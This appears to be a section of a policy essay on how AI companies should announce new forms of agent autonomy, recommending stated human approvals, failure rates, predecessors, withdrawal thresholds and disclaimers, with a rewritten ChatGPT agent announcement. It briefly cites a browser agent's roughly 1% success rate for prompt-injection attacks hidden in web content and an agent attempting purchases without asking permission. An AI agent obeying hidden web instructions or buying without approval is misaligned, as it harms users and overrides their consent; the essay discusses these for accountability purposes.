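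A company can also publicise an act without publishing the method. For software flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the documents describing the flaws. The hashes don't reveal the details, so software makers have time to repair the flaws. When Anthropic later releases the documents, anyone can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the text has not changed.

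The case for announcing a new kind of autonomy is therefore strongest once a company has begun to use it, even internally, because silence then mainly keeps critics from hearing about it. A company has better reason to stay quiet before anyone has used it, particularly if the announcement would help people cause harm.

### What an announcement should state

A company that announces a first can make people less likely to draw the wrong lesson, and it should start by saying who approved what. The coverage of the pizza order and of ING's payment is evidence that reports can mislead readers about the human role. No one has tested whether correcting this would change what readers accept. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have named who chose the programs, who checked the flaws and who decided to report them.

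Reporting failures has the best experimental support, because error rates strongly affected which drone people chose in the study by Rosendorf and colleagues. Whether that result applies to shopping or software is a matter of judgement, but a company that publicises one success without a failure rate leaves people to guess it. When Anthropic launched a new version of its browser agent, it reported that about 1% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in web content succeeded in its tests, and warned that this "still represents meaningful risk".

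The main reason to mention earlier cases is accuracy. It keeps readers from mistaking the tenth example of a practice for a breakthrough, and it points critics to evidence about how the earlier ones turned out. A list of predecessors might also persuade a hesitant company to adopt the practice, so the recommendation reflects a judgement that accurate information is worth this risk.

Announcements should also set conditions for withdrawal. The launch posts for computer use, Operator, ChatGPT agent, Instant Checkout and Mythos Preview do not name any result that would make the company withdraw the product. OpenAI came close when it promised to discuss its GPT-2 strategy again after six months, as did Anthropic when it promised a public report on Project Glasswing within 90 days. But setting a date for a report does not commit a company to act on its findings. If a company promised to switch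 off purchases once unapproved orders passed a certain rate, customers and regulators could hold it to that, though someone outside the company would need to count the unapproved orders. There is no evidence that such promises affect norms, and a company could choose a rate so high that it never had to act.

Finally, a company should state what its launch does not justify. The United States used Sputnik as a precedent for spy satellites, which is evidence that others will read a precedent broadly when it suits them. It doesn't show that a disclaimer would stop them, so this recommendation also rests on judgement. At the least, a disclaimer would let critics quote the company against anyone who cited its launch as a reason to go further.

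The AI Agent Index could add these five items to each entry, so developers would not need a new kind of document. Its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* already records when Anthropic launched computer use, who is responsible for it and what safety policies apply.

OpenAI's claim about ChatGPT agent shows what would change. In place of "the first time users can ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web", the company could have written:

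> ChatGPT subscribers in most countries can now ask it to act on websites for them. Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to do this through our separate agent, Operator, since January, and Anthropic has offered developers a similar ability since October 2024. ChatGPT should ask for your permission before it buys anything, and it should refuse to make bank transfers. In our tests it tried to buy something without asking in X of Y attempts. If this happens more often than Z in real use, we will switch purchases off. Our decision to launch an agent that asks first does not mean that it is acceptable to launch one that buys things without permission.

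OpenAI's launch post gives no figures for X and Y, and the company would have to choose Z. The new version is also far too long for a headline, but OpenAI could include the most important qualification: "ChatGPT can now shop online if you approve each purchase". Before a launch, a company could show this headline to some people and the original claim to others, then ask both groups who they think decides what to buy.
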